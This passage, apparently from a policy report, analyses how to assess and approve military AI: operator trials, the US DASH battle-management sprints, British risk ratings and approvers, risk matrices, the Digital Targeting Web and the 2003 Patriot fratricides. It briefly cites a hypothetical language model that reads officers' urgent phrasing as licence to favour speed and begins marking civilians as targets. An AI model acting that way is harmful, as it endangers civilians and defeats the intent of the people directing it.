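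The trials also have to be independent, and they often aren't. Sixty alerts shown to six operators provide less information than 60 alerts shown to 60 operators, because one operator's bad habit affects all ten of their decisions. Sixty recordings of the same flock of gulls would provide even less. The 4.9% is therefore the best case for a trial of that size, and it applies only to the conditions tested.

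Common errors are much easier to measure. The base needs about 100 independent false alerts in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between operators approving 10% of them and approving 25%. A trial of that size could show whether rushing makes operators worse, or whether a new display helps. For rare and catastrophic errors, the base has to rely mainly on limits that don't depend on operators being right, such as a gun that can't point at the town.

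### The US Air Force's DASH trials

The US Air Force has published results from several recent trials with real operators. Its Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) brings software developers together with battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons, for two weeks in Las Vegas.

DASH 2, in July 2025, tested AI tools for choosing the best available weapon for a target. Six companies and one military team built the tools. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* describes a sensible design in which developers first watched crews work without AI, and the final demonstrations compared people alone with people using the tools. DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame* adds that the test runs lasted 45 minutes.

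The tools were clearly faster, but the published figures are hard to reconcile. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, told DefenseScoop that the tools produced recommendations 16 times faster and produced 30 times as many. Robert Claude, a Space Force general, said in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* that they took eight seconds rather than 16 minutes, which is 120 times faster, and produced ten options rather than three. The two officers may have been describing different tools or different parts of the task.

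Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions for about 20 problems in an hour, or some 300 per problem. The Air Force reported error rates similar to those of people, and one tool's recommendations were valid about 70% of the time. At that rate, 6,000 solutions would include about 1,800 bad ones. The tools ranked their output, so the important figure is how often a bad option reached the top of the list and an operator accepted it, but the published accounts don't include that figure. Claude's example of a bad option was an infrared-guided weapon recommended in cloudy weather.

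DASH 3 followed in September 2025. American, Canadian and British operators planned whole courses of action. Henley (2026), in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, reports that the best tools produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of those plans were viable. People typically took around 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans were viable.

That is an impressive gap, but it compares the best software with typical people. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) notes that Air Force training doesn't usually cover this kind of scenario, which may help explain the 48%. Henley doesn't give a score for operators using the tool, which would be the most useful one for an impact assessment. Weather had exposed the faulty advice in DASH 2, but the DASH 3 simulation could not fully include weather, so staff added effects such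 as airfield closures by hand. The organisers watched for invented or irrelevant output and saw none. Operators grew to trust the tools more during the two weeks, but without planted mistakes it is hard to know whether they trusted them too much.

A sprint in 2026 combined tools from the first three trials. Henley, in *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*, quotes a captain whose team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one task. A week later, with the tool, the team completed five or six such tasks in the same time. By then the team also had another week of practice, and developers sitting behind the operators had been changing the software to suit them. Some of the improvement surely came from the tool, but this design can't show how much.

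Sprints like these help improve software but are a poor way to evaluate it. A team could use them during development, then freeze the software and test it with operators who have never met the developers.

The latest sprint ran the same baseline exercise with and without the companies' tools, and the rules of engagement changed during play. In *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, Henley describes software that showed vendors and operators the measurements from each run, but gives no results. Researchers also collected workload data in DASH 2, but the official account doesn't report the figures. The accounts of these trials don't show whether faster planning changed the risk to civilians, which DefenseScoop lists among the factors a battle manager weighs when choosing a weapon.

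### American test methods and offices since June 2026

The memorandum that President Trump signed in June 2026 calls for standard methods of testing AI for national security. The White House gave the defence secretary (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the director of national intelligence 120 days, until 3 October, to submit them. Two senior officials then review the methods before any publication, and some may stay classified. Publication has not been confirmed. The memorandum also calls for a plan that includes an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

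It is unclear whether the methods will cover operators. The White House defines reliability and robustness as properties of the system. Its definition of controllability is more promising, because it includes the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which usually requires a person who notices the problem in time. The memorandum doesn't withdraw the February 2025 guidebook by name, but parts of the guidebook depend on Directive 3000.09 and will need revision if the updated directive changes the requirements.

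In May 2025 Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered cuts to the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, which oversees realistic testing of major weapons. Its authorised civilian posts fell from 89 that month to 30 in June, then rose to 45 by January 2026, according to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The number of programmes it oversees fell from 265 to 173 in a year, for several reasons. Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to reach troops with undocumented shortcomings.

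A small purchase like the drone aid might never have been on the office's list. GAO has asked whether Congress should explicitly require oversight of programmes that use a faster route to the troops, as many new AI tools are likely to do. In a separate review of test policy, GAO recommended involving testers when programmes plan their purchases, testing in repeated rounds and seeking users' views throughout. The Pentagon agreed with seven of the review's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one.

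Outsiders can also see less of the results. In August 2026 two members of Congress demanded an explanation after the test office removed all public reports from its website (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). The Pentagon says the cuts to the office will save money. The reports were a free source of independent evidence for an allied air base considering an American system. Without them, the base may have to pay for more tests of its own or rely on the supplier's claims.

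## Rating the risks and approving use

The assessors now have a hazard analysis, trial results and a list of the people the drone aid could hurt. In Britain, the next step is to rate the risk, because the rating determines who decides whether the base may use the aid.

### The British scale

The Ministry of Defence requires an overall ethical risk rating for every use of AI. The team chooses one of five levels based on how severe the harm would be and how likely it is.

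| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A body that oversees the whole of defence, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investment Approvals Committee |
| Moderate or minor | The defence organisation that owns the project, which may delegate the decision |

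The level of approval required depends on the residual risk, not the price. Even a cheap drone aid can need a minister's approval if it might shoot down a pilot. For AI components that carry major risk or worse, the team should also record why it prefers AI to existing technology and get a more senior authority to agree with its reasoning.

AI merits "special attention" when it is used in kinetic effects, meaning physical force such as gunfire, or in novel or contentious applications. The drone aid's two firing modes clearly count as kinetic effects. Under the directive, special attention applications "and any AI-enabled projects" must go to the ministry's AI policy unit where the level of risk warrants top-level ownership. This could mean that every weapon must go to the unit, or only those with a high risk rating. If only those with a high rating must go, a team that gives its gun a moderate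 rating needn't tell the unit about it.

If significant harm is imminent, severe harm is already happening or a catastrophic risk is present, the directive also requires development or use to stop "in a safe manner" until the risk is manageable. It doesn't say who gives the order. At the air base it would have to be someone on shift, and that person needs to know what replaces the aid, since switching it off during an attack could also kill people.

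Risk labels vary between documents. The directive's table runs from minor to critical, but a later paragraph tells project leaders to inform their Responsible AI Senior Officer about "medium or high" risks. The ethics panel's minutes describe a toolkit that uses medium, high and very high. "Medium" presumably means "moderate", but "high" could mean major or severe, which have different approvers, so a team should write down which scale it uses.

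### Rating the drone aid twice

The ministry has not published its definitions of a severe impact or a likely one, so this example uses an invented scale. It assumes that the aid fires only with approval and that the gun physically can't point at the town. The worst remaining mistake is firing at a crewed aircraft. The example assumes that one in 1,000 wrong engagements is against a crewed aircraft and the rest are against birds and small drones. The risk is rated severe if the base would fire at a crewed aircraft more than once in ten years, and major if less often.

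With careful operators, the base fires at about four harmless objects a month, and with rushed operators at about ten.

| Wrong engagements a month | Base fires at a crewed aircraft | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | About once in 21 years | Major |
| 10 | About once in 8 years | Severe |

The software is the same in both rows, but the team would send the aid to a committee if it tested rested volunteers and to the Second Permanent Under Secretary if it tested the ordinary night shift. The trial conditions should therefore appear next to the rating, along with the changes to the rota that would make the rating wrong.

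### What a second checker is worth

Suppose the base has the rushed operators and proposes that a second person also approve every shot. If this person stops half of the wrong shots that get past the first, the number falls from ten a month to five. The base would then fire at a crewed aircraft about once in 17 years, and the rating would drop to major.

The halving depends on the second person having time to look at every request and judging each one separately, and on the first operator staying as careful as before. If the first operator relaxes because somebody else will check, and approves half of the 39 false alerts, about 20 wrong shots reach the second person. Stopping half of those leaves ten, the same number the base started with. If both people look at the same blurred camera picture, the second may stop only one wrong shot in ten, which leaves nine a month and a severe rating.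 Two people judging independently, each approving 25% of false alerts, would let through only two or three. A trial could show which of these estimates is most accurate.

The directive doesn't require that trial before a team can count the safeguard. A residual rating assumes that the safeguards work, and the people who own the risk judge whether the evidence for that is good enough. On the invented scale, a team could lower the rating to major just by claiming that the second person stops two wrong shots in ten. A more careful team that measured one in ten would keep the severe rating and need approval from someone more senior. The first team would get easier approval, from someone less likely to have the staff to question its claim.

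This is a fault in the rule, but an approver can correct for it. The team could rate the risk with and without each safeguard, and treat any untested safeguard as having no effect. A rating such as "severe, or major if the second checker works" would show the approver what to ask about. American teams do part of this, because CDAO asks them to record an evaluated risk and a residual risk for each item, and whether they will avoid, reduce, transfer or accept the risk.

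### The American guide on risk

The Pentagon's equivalent is the Defense AI Guide on Risk (DAGR), which accompanies the SHIELD assessment. It also treats risk as a function of likelihood and consequence. Johnson and Hanna (2024), in *DAGR, SHIELD, and the DoD Responsible AI Toolkit*, list its five components:

- an account of how AI risks shift and affect each other
- STOPES, a checklist of social, technological, operational, political, economic and sustainability factors
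- DISARM, a hierarchy of risks to data, infrastructure, security, accountability, resources and the running of the model
- questions for a team to discuss
- a process for evaluating risk, in words or numbers.

CDAO suggests using DISARM to decide which risks come first, but DISARM is mostly about the health of the system. The risk to a patient in a delayed ambulance doesn't fit any of its six headings, so it has to be considered under the "social" part of STOPES.

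DAGR includes two ideas that the British table lacks. When AI systems feed each other, the risk depends on how much each relies on the others. Johnson and Hanna also count the risks of innovating too slowly, so a base with no drone warning would record that as a risk.

DAGR doesn't connect a rating to a decision. The US Department of Defense states that the guide's questions are not "go/no-go criteria" and give nobody authority to operate a system. In a separate list of questions, the department asks each project to identify its Authorizing Official, the person who grants permission to deploy. An American team can therefore complete the guide, find a very serious risk and still have no rule requiring it to refer the risk to anyone senior. The British link between rating and approver is the better design, even with its loophole.

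### What is wrong with risk matrices

A risk matrix is a chart that combines likelihood and impact into a single risk level. The best-known criticism is Louis Anthony Cox's mathematical analysis, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008). Cox found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than one in ten randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, or give a smaller risk a higher rating than a larger one.

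The invented scale has both faults. Four and eight wrong engagements a month both count as major, even though eight is twice as many, while nine counts as severe.

The matrix can rank two risks in the wrong order. Suppose one impact band covers anything from one death to ten. An accident that kills ten people once in 11 years is rated major, and an accident that kills one person once in nine years is rated severe. The first kills about 0.9 people a year on average and the second about 0.1, so the matrix gives the higher rating to the risk that is about eight times smaller.

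Cox also showed that risk matrices can do worse than chance when frequent harms are mild and rare ones are grave. Air defence looks much like this, because the base closes the road most weeks but would hardly ever shoot at a pilot.

Risk matrices remain in use because they are quick and a committee can't read every calculation in every project. The British scheme also uses the risk level mainly to choose an approver, and a coarse scale does much less harm there than it would in deciding which safeguard to buy. The harm grows if the approver sees only the word "major". Jin and Kapusta (2025), from the US defence department and the research organisation MITRE, write about claims-based assurance, which could support the rating. A team states a claim, such as "operators stop three in four wrong shots at night", and attaches the argument and evidence for it. An approver can then reject one claim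 without disputing the overall rating.

### Harms to different people, and military effectiveness

The overall rating has to combine all the risks, but the published part of the directive gives no method for doing so. Suppose a team scores five risks from 1 (minor) to 5 (critical), and gets one 5 and four 1s. The average is 1.8, which looks like a moderate project that the base's own organisation could approve. Using the highest score instead would make the project critical. That is much safer, but it doesn't account for harms that add up. If the closed road, the night alarms and the cameras each cause moderate harm on the same street, the overall rating is still moderate.

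Adding up the harms doesn't solve the problem either. The second checker approves 95% of true alerts and wrongly rejects the rest, so about one more hostile drone gets through each month. Suppose each of these drones has a one in 100 chance of killing somebody on the base. The checker prevents five wrong shots a month, of which an expected 0.005 would be at a crewed aircraft, but allows an expected 0.01 deaths on the base. Even if every shot at a crewed aircraft killed one pilot, adding the checker would raise the expected number of deaths while improving the rating.

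The base can't decide whether to drop the checker from the arithmetic alone. Service personnel accept some danger as part of the job, and the base owes them protection from attack. The pilot of a light aircraft hasn't agreed to any such danger, and would be killed by the base itself. Some people would put much more weight on that difference than others. The calculation would also change if each drone were more likely to kill someone, and an attack on fuel or munitions could kill dozens.

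The directive acknowledges that ethical risks may require trade-offs with operational effectiveness, and it calls on teams to weigh its principles against each other. It gives no formula for doing so, which is probably wise. But the approver should then see the trade-off itself, because a rating such as "Residual risk: major" hides that anyone made a choice. The assessment should have a line for each affected group, so that the approver can see, for example, who benefits from five fewer wrong shots a month and who bears the risk of one more hostile drone getting through.

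### Urgent requirements

Suppose that drones start attacking the base every week, and the commander wants the aid on Friday. The ministry accepts that a fast-moving operation can leave considerable uncertainty. It requires the owners of the risk to understand that uncertainty and to tell everyone involved in operating the system about it. The paragraph that sets this requirement doesn't extend it to people in the town, who aren't involved in operating the system.

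The base could approve only the advise mode on Friday, since a person still makes every decision to shoot in that mode, and keep both firing modes locked until the trials are finished. Because temporary equipment often stays in use, the approval would carry an end date, after which the aid switches off unless somebody renews the approval.

A team can also misuse split approval. It might get the "advise" mode approved as a moderate risk, then present "act on approval" as a small change to a system already in service, and then do the same for "act unless stopped". The person who approves the first step should know what later steps are planned, and each new mode needs its own rating from scratch.

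The duty to halt still applies when the need is urgent. If anything, it matters more then, because staff at the base will be learning about the aid's faults during real attacks.

### Who checks the rating

The project team normally rates the risk of its own project, and the rating determines how senior the next reviewer is. If the team rates the risk too low, whether by mistake or deliberately, the project doesn't reach the senior reviewers who are most likely to notice the error.

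The directive offers some protection by recommending, but not requiring, that large projects and those with significant ethical risk have an Ethics Manager and an independent means of ethics assurance. The Ethics Manager can be someone who already has another job, such as the safety or quality manager, if they are competent and independent enough. This protection also depends on somebody having already recognised that the risk is significant.

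The Responsible AI Senior Officers don't fill the gap. They make sure that processes exist, but they don't act as developers, testers or certifiers and aren't responsible for system-level assurance, according to *Laying the Groundwork*, the MOD's October 2025 report on their work. Most risks stay at the local level, and project leaders pass the more significant ones upwards. The report lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the army to the Oil and Pipeline Agency, and over half had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics. The report describes the ministry's implementation of responsible AI as at a "formative stage".

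The report also concludes that the level of governance matches the level of AI activity. This may be true, but the evidence is what the organisations wrote about themselves. The report aims to measure how mature the organisations are and does not cover the wider effects of AI. It records the army's concern about too much bureaucracy but does not show whether any project got the wrong rating.

Another defence organisation could test the risk ratings inexpensively by re-rating a random sample of projects without seeing the original ratings. If the navy's assessors rate a third of the air force's "moderate" projects as "major", at least one service's ratings are unreliable.

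The ministry seems to do little central checking of AI use in its own documents. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reports a reply to a freedom of information request, which showed that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated material. The directive requires products made with AI to include a statement of this, and its own foreword includes one. A busy team would probably use a language model to draft a document as long as an impact assessment, and an approver would want to know whether anyone at the base had actually considered the ambulance.

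The Pentagon has had trouble keeping a reviewing body going. According to Bot Mutiny, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress, found that the Pentagon's council for coordinating responsible AI had no charter and held no meetings between late 2024 and August 2025. Officials blamed other priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. Officials in four parts of the department told GAO that during the gap they had run into problems that collaboration would have helped with. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendation to define the council's roles and how often it meets. GAO also records that in August 2025 the department moved the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which oversees responsible AI, from under the deputy secretary to under the official in charge of research and engineering. CDAO is supposed to slow down bad projects,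 but it now reports to an official whose main job is producing new ones.

### The Digital Targeting Web

The Digital Targeting Web is Britain's largest test of this system. POST, the British Parliament's research office, describes it as a series of interconnected systems that will link weapons and let forces make and carry out targeting decisions faster. The first elements were due in 2026. Drone Wars' *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* puts the cost at £1.8 billion, citing the government's Defence Investment Plan.

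Armed forces have a military reason to share data quickly: if a force takes an hour to pass on a target's position, the target will often have left. The Ministry of Defence's *Digital Targeting Web Challenge Book 2026* (2026) argues that data must move freely if the armed forces are to "fight fast enough" to defeat their adversaries. Ukraine's government says that its comparable system, DELTA, supported up to 2,000 successful strikes a day in 2025.

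In November 2026 the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, a British non-profit newsroom, reported on documents about the web that contained the phrase "autonomous by default, human by exception". If the phrase describes the decision to fire, it is the drone aid's act-unless-stopped mode on a national scale, and hard to reconcile with the ministry's policy of always requiring human involvement that achieves meaningful control. If it describes how data travels from a radar to a headquarters, it is unremarkable, because there is little reason for a person to approve each radar track. An impact assessment of the web would mostly have to establish which reading applies to each function, by finding out what happens when no person acts.

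Human checks are feasible at high speed more often than people assume. Spending five minutes on each of 2,000 strikes a day would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight-hour shifts. A real force would need more people because targets arrive in bursts, but a £1.8 billion programme could plausibly staff this. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, by the London defence think tank RUSI, recommends delegating authority so that forces can act quickly, while keeping robust legal and ethical safeguards. That is sensible but incomplete, because delegation also changes who sees the risk.

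The rating scheme fits the web badly because it rates each use case separately. Suppose a target passes through ten linked tools, each with a 1% chance of introducing a serious error. Each team could reasonably call its own tool a minor risk. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or nearly 10%. Some later tools may catch earlier mistakes, and others will pass them on with more confidence. DAGR's attention to dependency is useful here, and the web needs a rating as a whole as well as for its parts. The Cyber & Specialist Operations Command and the National Armaments Director Group lead the web jointly, so somebody must also decide which of them is responsible for that rating. RUSI's *The UK's Digital Targeting Web* calls the concept strong but says its success depends on aligning organisations, technology, trust and operational focus.

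The ministry's AI Ethics Advisory Panel would be an obvious place to discuss all this, but the Bureau reported that it had been inactive since December 2025. The panel had met ten times between its creation in 2021 and October 2025, or roughly twice a year, so a gap of eleven months is long even for this panel. During that gap, Cole and Wilkinson (2026) report in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails*, Britain made an agreement in August that lets it train military AI on Ukrainian battlefield data, and an AI and autonomy partnership with the United States in September. The panel cannot block a project, and only when it meets can it ask awkward questions and publish minutes that let outsiders see them.

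### Secrecy and outside review

The ministry has good reasons to keep parts of an assessment secret, because the details most useful to a reviewer are also the most useful to an enemy. If the drone aid often misses one type of drone in fog, an attacker who reads that could choose that type and attack in fog.

The courts have mostly accepted this kind of argument. Ceri Gibbons, a campaigner, asked for the ministry's targeting policy and received a redacted version. Paines and Blake (2021) explain that the ministry relied on exemptions for security bodies and defence, and argued that further disclosure would harm military capability. The tribunal dismissed the appeal in *Ceri Gibbons v The Information Commissioner & Anor*. Campaigners have also tried to gather the information themselves. In *Killing By Code*, Drone Wars lists British military AI programmes, including Sapient, which the forces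 adopted for counter-drone systems, and complains that the ministry refused to give details. Overton (2026), in *Britain's military AI revolution*, raises concerns about secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. Both publications come from groups that campaign against armed violence or drones. Without access, these groups can more easily show that information is missing than that a system is dangerous.

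Much of the information outsiders want would not help an attacker. The ministry could publish its definitions of impact and likelihood, the number of projects at each level, how many it rejected or halted, and how often a second assessor disagreed with the first, all without revealing what a sensor can see. The directive says that defence must be seen to be ethical, with as much transparency as security allows, and by that standard there is no obvious reason to keep the rating scale private.

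Somebody with security clearance and no stake in the project can read the secret parts. GAO does roughly this for Congress. Its survey of ten Pentagon projects found gaps in monitoring without revealing how any weapon works. Cole and Wilkinson want Britain to make testing mandatory and be more open about how it puts military AI into use. Testing would produce the evidence, but an outside reader would still need the right to see it and to say publicly that a rating was too low.

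## Why the consequences are hard to predict

Approval of the drone aid relies on a forecast of how people will use it. The rating depends on how often operators approve false alerts, how many operators are on shift and which mode the commander chooses, all of which can change after approval. Trials are too small to catch the rarest errors, but a bigger trial would remove only part of the uncertainty because the aid, its users and opposing forces will change after the test.

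### The work changes when the tool arrives

Assessors collect evidence about the job as people do it today, but the new tool will create a different job that nobody can observe yet. David Woods and Sidney Dekker, who study how people work with complex technology, called this the "envisioned world" problem. They warned in 2000 that plans for the future job tend to be vague about daily practice, and that the plans' advocates are too confident that only the intended effects will follow.

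At the air base, an assessor can interview the guards who now watch the sky all night. They know what makes watching hard, but they can't describe a job that consists mainly of rejecting false alerts, because none of them has done it. Other people will also change what they do. Pilots at the local flying club, for example, might start telephoning the base before every flight, which would make false alerts easier to reject but add dozens of calls to a shift.

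Sometimes the buyers don't know what they want from the tool. *Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025) compares cryptography with AI that advises leaders on whether to go to war. People who encrypt a message know what they want, and they can tell that the code has failed if the enemy acts on what they wrote. Leaders who want "the right advice" about a war often can't define it more precisely beforehand, and they can't check it afterwards because nobody sees how the other decision would have turned out. The drone aid falls in between. The base will know if a missed drone hits a fuel tank, but if the gun destroys a small object over open water, the base may never learn what it was.

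Benefits can be as hard to foresee as harms. Müller and colleagues recall that the first aeroplane flew in 1903, a pilot took off from a stationary ship in 1910, and another landed on a moving ship in 1917. The second pilot died five days later trying to repeat the landing. By the Second World War, aircraft carriers were central to the great navies. An assessor in 1917 would have had good evidence that landing on ships was dangerous, but very little evidence of how valuable it would become.

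### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that designers automate the tasks they understand and leave the rest to people, along with the duty to watch the machine and take over when it fails. The irony is that people keep the hardest work but lose the routine practice that prepared them for it. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026) summarises part of her argument as the claim that automation leaves people with monitoring, the role they are worst at. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) extends it to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a user's behalf, and argues that overseeing them weakens the abilities an overseer needs.

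A better system can make this worse, which makes the consequences harder to forecast. Operators who examine 58 alerts a month instead of 1,000 objects get about a seventeenth of the practice. If an upgrade then reduces the aid's misses from one hostile drone a month to one every five months, an operator who works a quarter of the shifts would be on duty for a miss about once in 20 months, perhaps once in an entire posting. The upgrade makes the base safer on average, but the operator who has to notice the next drone the aid misses may never have seen it miss one.

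A trial before deployment can't measure how learning the trade with the aid affects people, because its participants learned without it. The same trial, repeated three years later with identical software, could produce a worse result. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) proposes testing what people can notice, challenge and do after a period of working with AI, and comparing them with people who had a different history. The base could compare recruits who trained with the aid with recruits who trained without it, but it won't have any of the first group until the aid is in use.

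### Users find their own ways of working

The crew of the American destroyer USS John S. McCain had trouble with the touch screens that controlled steering and engine power. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of how software contributes to military accidents, reports that operators regularly disabled the touch screen to avoid accidental rudder changes and ignored fault notices they found hard to interpret. The captain, who didn't understand some of the automated functions, had become used to running the system in backup mode, which removed built-in safeguards and let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering. In August 2017, about an hour after the captain switched to backup mode, the ship turned into the path of an oil tanker near Singapore, and ten sailors died in the collision.

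Each of these habits made sense to the person who adopted it. An assessor working from the manual would have listed backup mode as an emergency measure.

Users are most likely to work around a safeguard they dislike. *Cybernetic and Epistemic* cites a 2021 experiment in which people relied less on wrong AI advice if they had to decide before seeing it, but preferred and trusted the designs that didn't require this. If the base requires operators to record their own judgement before the aid displays its score, some will soon type "unsure" every time.

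People also use equipment for longer than its designers expect, or for other purposes. During the 1991 Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery failed to intercept a Scud missile that struck an American barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers. The battery's computer had a timing error that grew the longer it ran, and the soldiers operating it had run it for a long time without restarting it. Ding notes that specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they doubted that anyone would run the computer for so long.

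Anyone can put a general-purpose language model to a new use by typing a different request. A base might buy one to write shift reports, and within a month an officer could be asking it which alerts look hostile. The supplier may also replace the model with a newer version that the assessors have not tested. *AI Decision Support Systems*, by the American policy institute IAPS, describes the Pentagon moving such systems from experiments to wider operational use, including in Iran, which an assessment written for the experiments would not cover.

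*Iterative Assessment for Military Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems* (Kwik, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a fault that depends on how users behave. Officers who are short of time phrase their requests to a language model urgently. The model treats the urgency as an instruction to favour speed over accuracy and begins to identify civilians as targets. The testers never found this because they didn't write like officers under pressure. Kwik notes that simulating a stressful operation might have exposed the fault, but people who know they are in a simulation may respond differently.

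### Enemies adapt, and war is unlike the trial

In 1942, American codebreakers suspected that the Japanese navy's codeword "AF" stood for Midway, an island in the Pacific. To check, they had a false message broadcast saying that Midway was short of water. The Japanese then reported that "AF" was running low on water, which confirmed the target of their planned attack. Testing the code's mathematics would not have revealed that its users could be tricked in this way. Müller and colleagues use this example to show that much of the weakness of a code comes from how people use it.

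An attacker could do something similar at the air base without touching the software. If the base protects drivers by lowering the barrier on the town road at every alert, anyone with a few cheap drones and a view of the road can work out what the aid detects and what it doesn't.

Trials can leave out the enemy's choices even when they use real crews. Before the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, Congress's auditors had been examining tests of Aegis, the ship's combat system. According to Ding, the simulated threats came only from a predictable area, and crews knew something was about to happen when aircraft left the test range. Crews could guess the direction, timing and type of attack. The auditors published their report three weeks after the shootdown but had finished their interviews in March, so hindsight doesn't explain the criticism.

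AI systems that learn from data add a further difficulty because nobody can reliably predict how they will behave in conditions unlike those of their training, as Americans for Responsible Innovation's advocacy paper *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) notes. Testers can add only the conditions they think of. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) likewise notes that tests before deployment look for anticipated failures in controlled settings. Kwik imagines a drone whose testers checked how it responded to the region's traditional clothing, but which still kills civilians because a certain pattern confuses it only from one angle.

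Rare failures also tend to coincide more often than they would if they were unrelated. Suppose the air base's flight list is out of date on one shift in 100, and the base's link to headquarters fails on one shift in 100. If the two failures are unrelated, both happen on one shift in 10,000. But if the list arrives over that link, one broken cable causes both, and on nearly one shift in 100 the operator has an outdated list and cannot ask headquarters about it.

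Separate systems can combine in other ways that nobody intended. The official investigation of the Vincennes shootdown found that Aegis had supplied accurate data, including that the airliner was climbing, but the crew reported it as descending. They may have been given data for a different aircraft, according to a later reconstruction by a naval officer, Kristen Ann Dotterway. The computer may have replaced the airliner's track number with one that another ship had entered, then given the old number to a US Navy aircraft that was landing on a carrier. Crew members who asked about the old number would then have received correct data about the Navy aircraft instead of the airliner. If this happened, it complicates Kahn and colleagues' account that the crew simply rejected a correct identification.

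### The Patriot incidents of 2003

The Patriot accidents of the Iraq war involved nearly all of these mechanisms, and investigators documented the accidents unusually well. Patriot has two firing modes. In semi-automatic mode, it fires only if an operator approves, like the drone aid's act-on-approval mode. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

Just before three in the morning on 23 March 2003, local time, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot crew watching for ballistic missiles saw the symbol for a radar-seeking anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. Their equipment sent the signal that asks an aircraft to identify itself as a friend, and got no answer. They had about a minute to decide. They fired, and both airmen died. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A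 ZG710* (2004) summarises the findings of the RAF board of inquiry, which identified several contributory factors:

- **The software's criteria.** Programmers had based them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, so they were broad enough to fit a descending Tornado. The board thought they should have reflected the known Iraqi threat.
- **Rules and training.** The rules of engagement were not robust enough to protect a misclassified friendly aircraft. The Army trained crews to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, with little practice at spotting false alarms. If this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.
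- **Missing equipment.** The battery's communications suite was still on its way from the United States. The crew spoke to headquarters through a neighbouring battery's radio and couldn't see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a simpler identification signal that all coalition aircraft used, and the board thought the poor communications might have contributed to that.
- **The Tornado's own equipment.** Its identification system had a fault, most likely in the power supply, of which the cockpit gave no warning. Ground crew had checked the system before take-off and found it working.
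- **Routes and instructions.** Planners had not allowed for the positions of the Patriot batteries when they set the route home, and the instructions on flying without identification equipment were misleading.

Announcing the findings to Parliament, the defence minister, Caplin (2004), said that no single cause was to blame.

Two days after the shootdown, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, and nobody was hurt.

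By the third incident, about a week later, Patriot units had put their launchers on standby as a safeguard after the loss of the Tornado (Hawley, 2017, *Patriot Wars*). The system could stay in automatic mode, but it couldn't fire until somebody made a launcher ready, which gave commanders a chance to check the target again. Then the radar reported a ballistic missile that didn't exist. Patriot radars placed close together and following the same aircraft could create such "ghost tracks", according to Ding. The officer in charge at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The missile searched for its target with its own sensor, found a US Navy F/A-18 and killed the pilot.

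An Army inquiry recommended a reprimand for the officer because he hadn't stopped the missile after launch. Hawley, a psychologist who worked on the Army's later study of the accidents, thought the reprimand was unwarranted because he believed the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force then took away the batteries' authority to fire without its permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a crew to ask permission, so this largely removed the protection Patriot was there to provide. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came. Patriot had made only 11 or 12 engagements in the war, depending on the count, and two of them had destroyed friendly aircraft.

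### Which causes an assessment could have found

| Cause | What people knew beforehand | Could an assessment have found it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile criteria that fitted friendly aircraft | Operational tests had revealed the risk | Yes |
| Crews trained to trust the system | Hawley had warned about this in 1992 | Yes |
| Unreliable identification of friendly aircraft | The problem had appeared in training exercises | Yes |
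| A battery without its communications and codes | Equipment often arrives late in war | Yes, as a condition to test, though not the date |
| Hidden fault in the Tornado | Nobody on the ground or in the cockpit noticed it | Only by studying the aircraft and Patriot together |
| Ghost tracks from neighbouring radars | Hard to foresee, though visible with several radars running | Perhaps, in a large enough trial |
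| An order to get ready that caused a launch | The standby procedure was only days old | Not before deployment |

For at least three of the seven causes, the Army had the information and didn't act on it. Ding cites Paul Scharre, an expert on autonomous weapons, who found that developers hadn't corrected the confusion between aircraft and anti-radiation missiles and that trainers hadn't told operators about it. A Pentagon advisory board that reviewed the war in 2005 was "puzzled" that the identification problem had never attracted enough support for a robust fix.

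This makes the accidents look more predictable than they were, because warnings that came true are easy to find afterwards. Nobody has listed the other warnings from those years about Patriot problems that never happened, and the officials who ignored Hawley may have been ignoring a dozen other people too. An assessor who lists 40 hazards will usually include the one that later causes an accident, but to be useful the assessor also has to rank it near the top.

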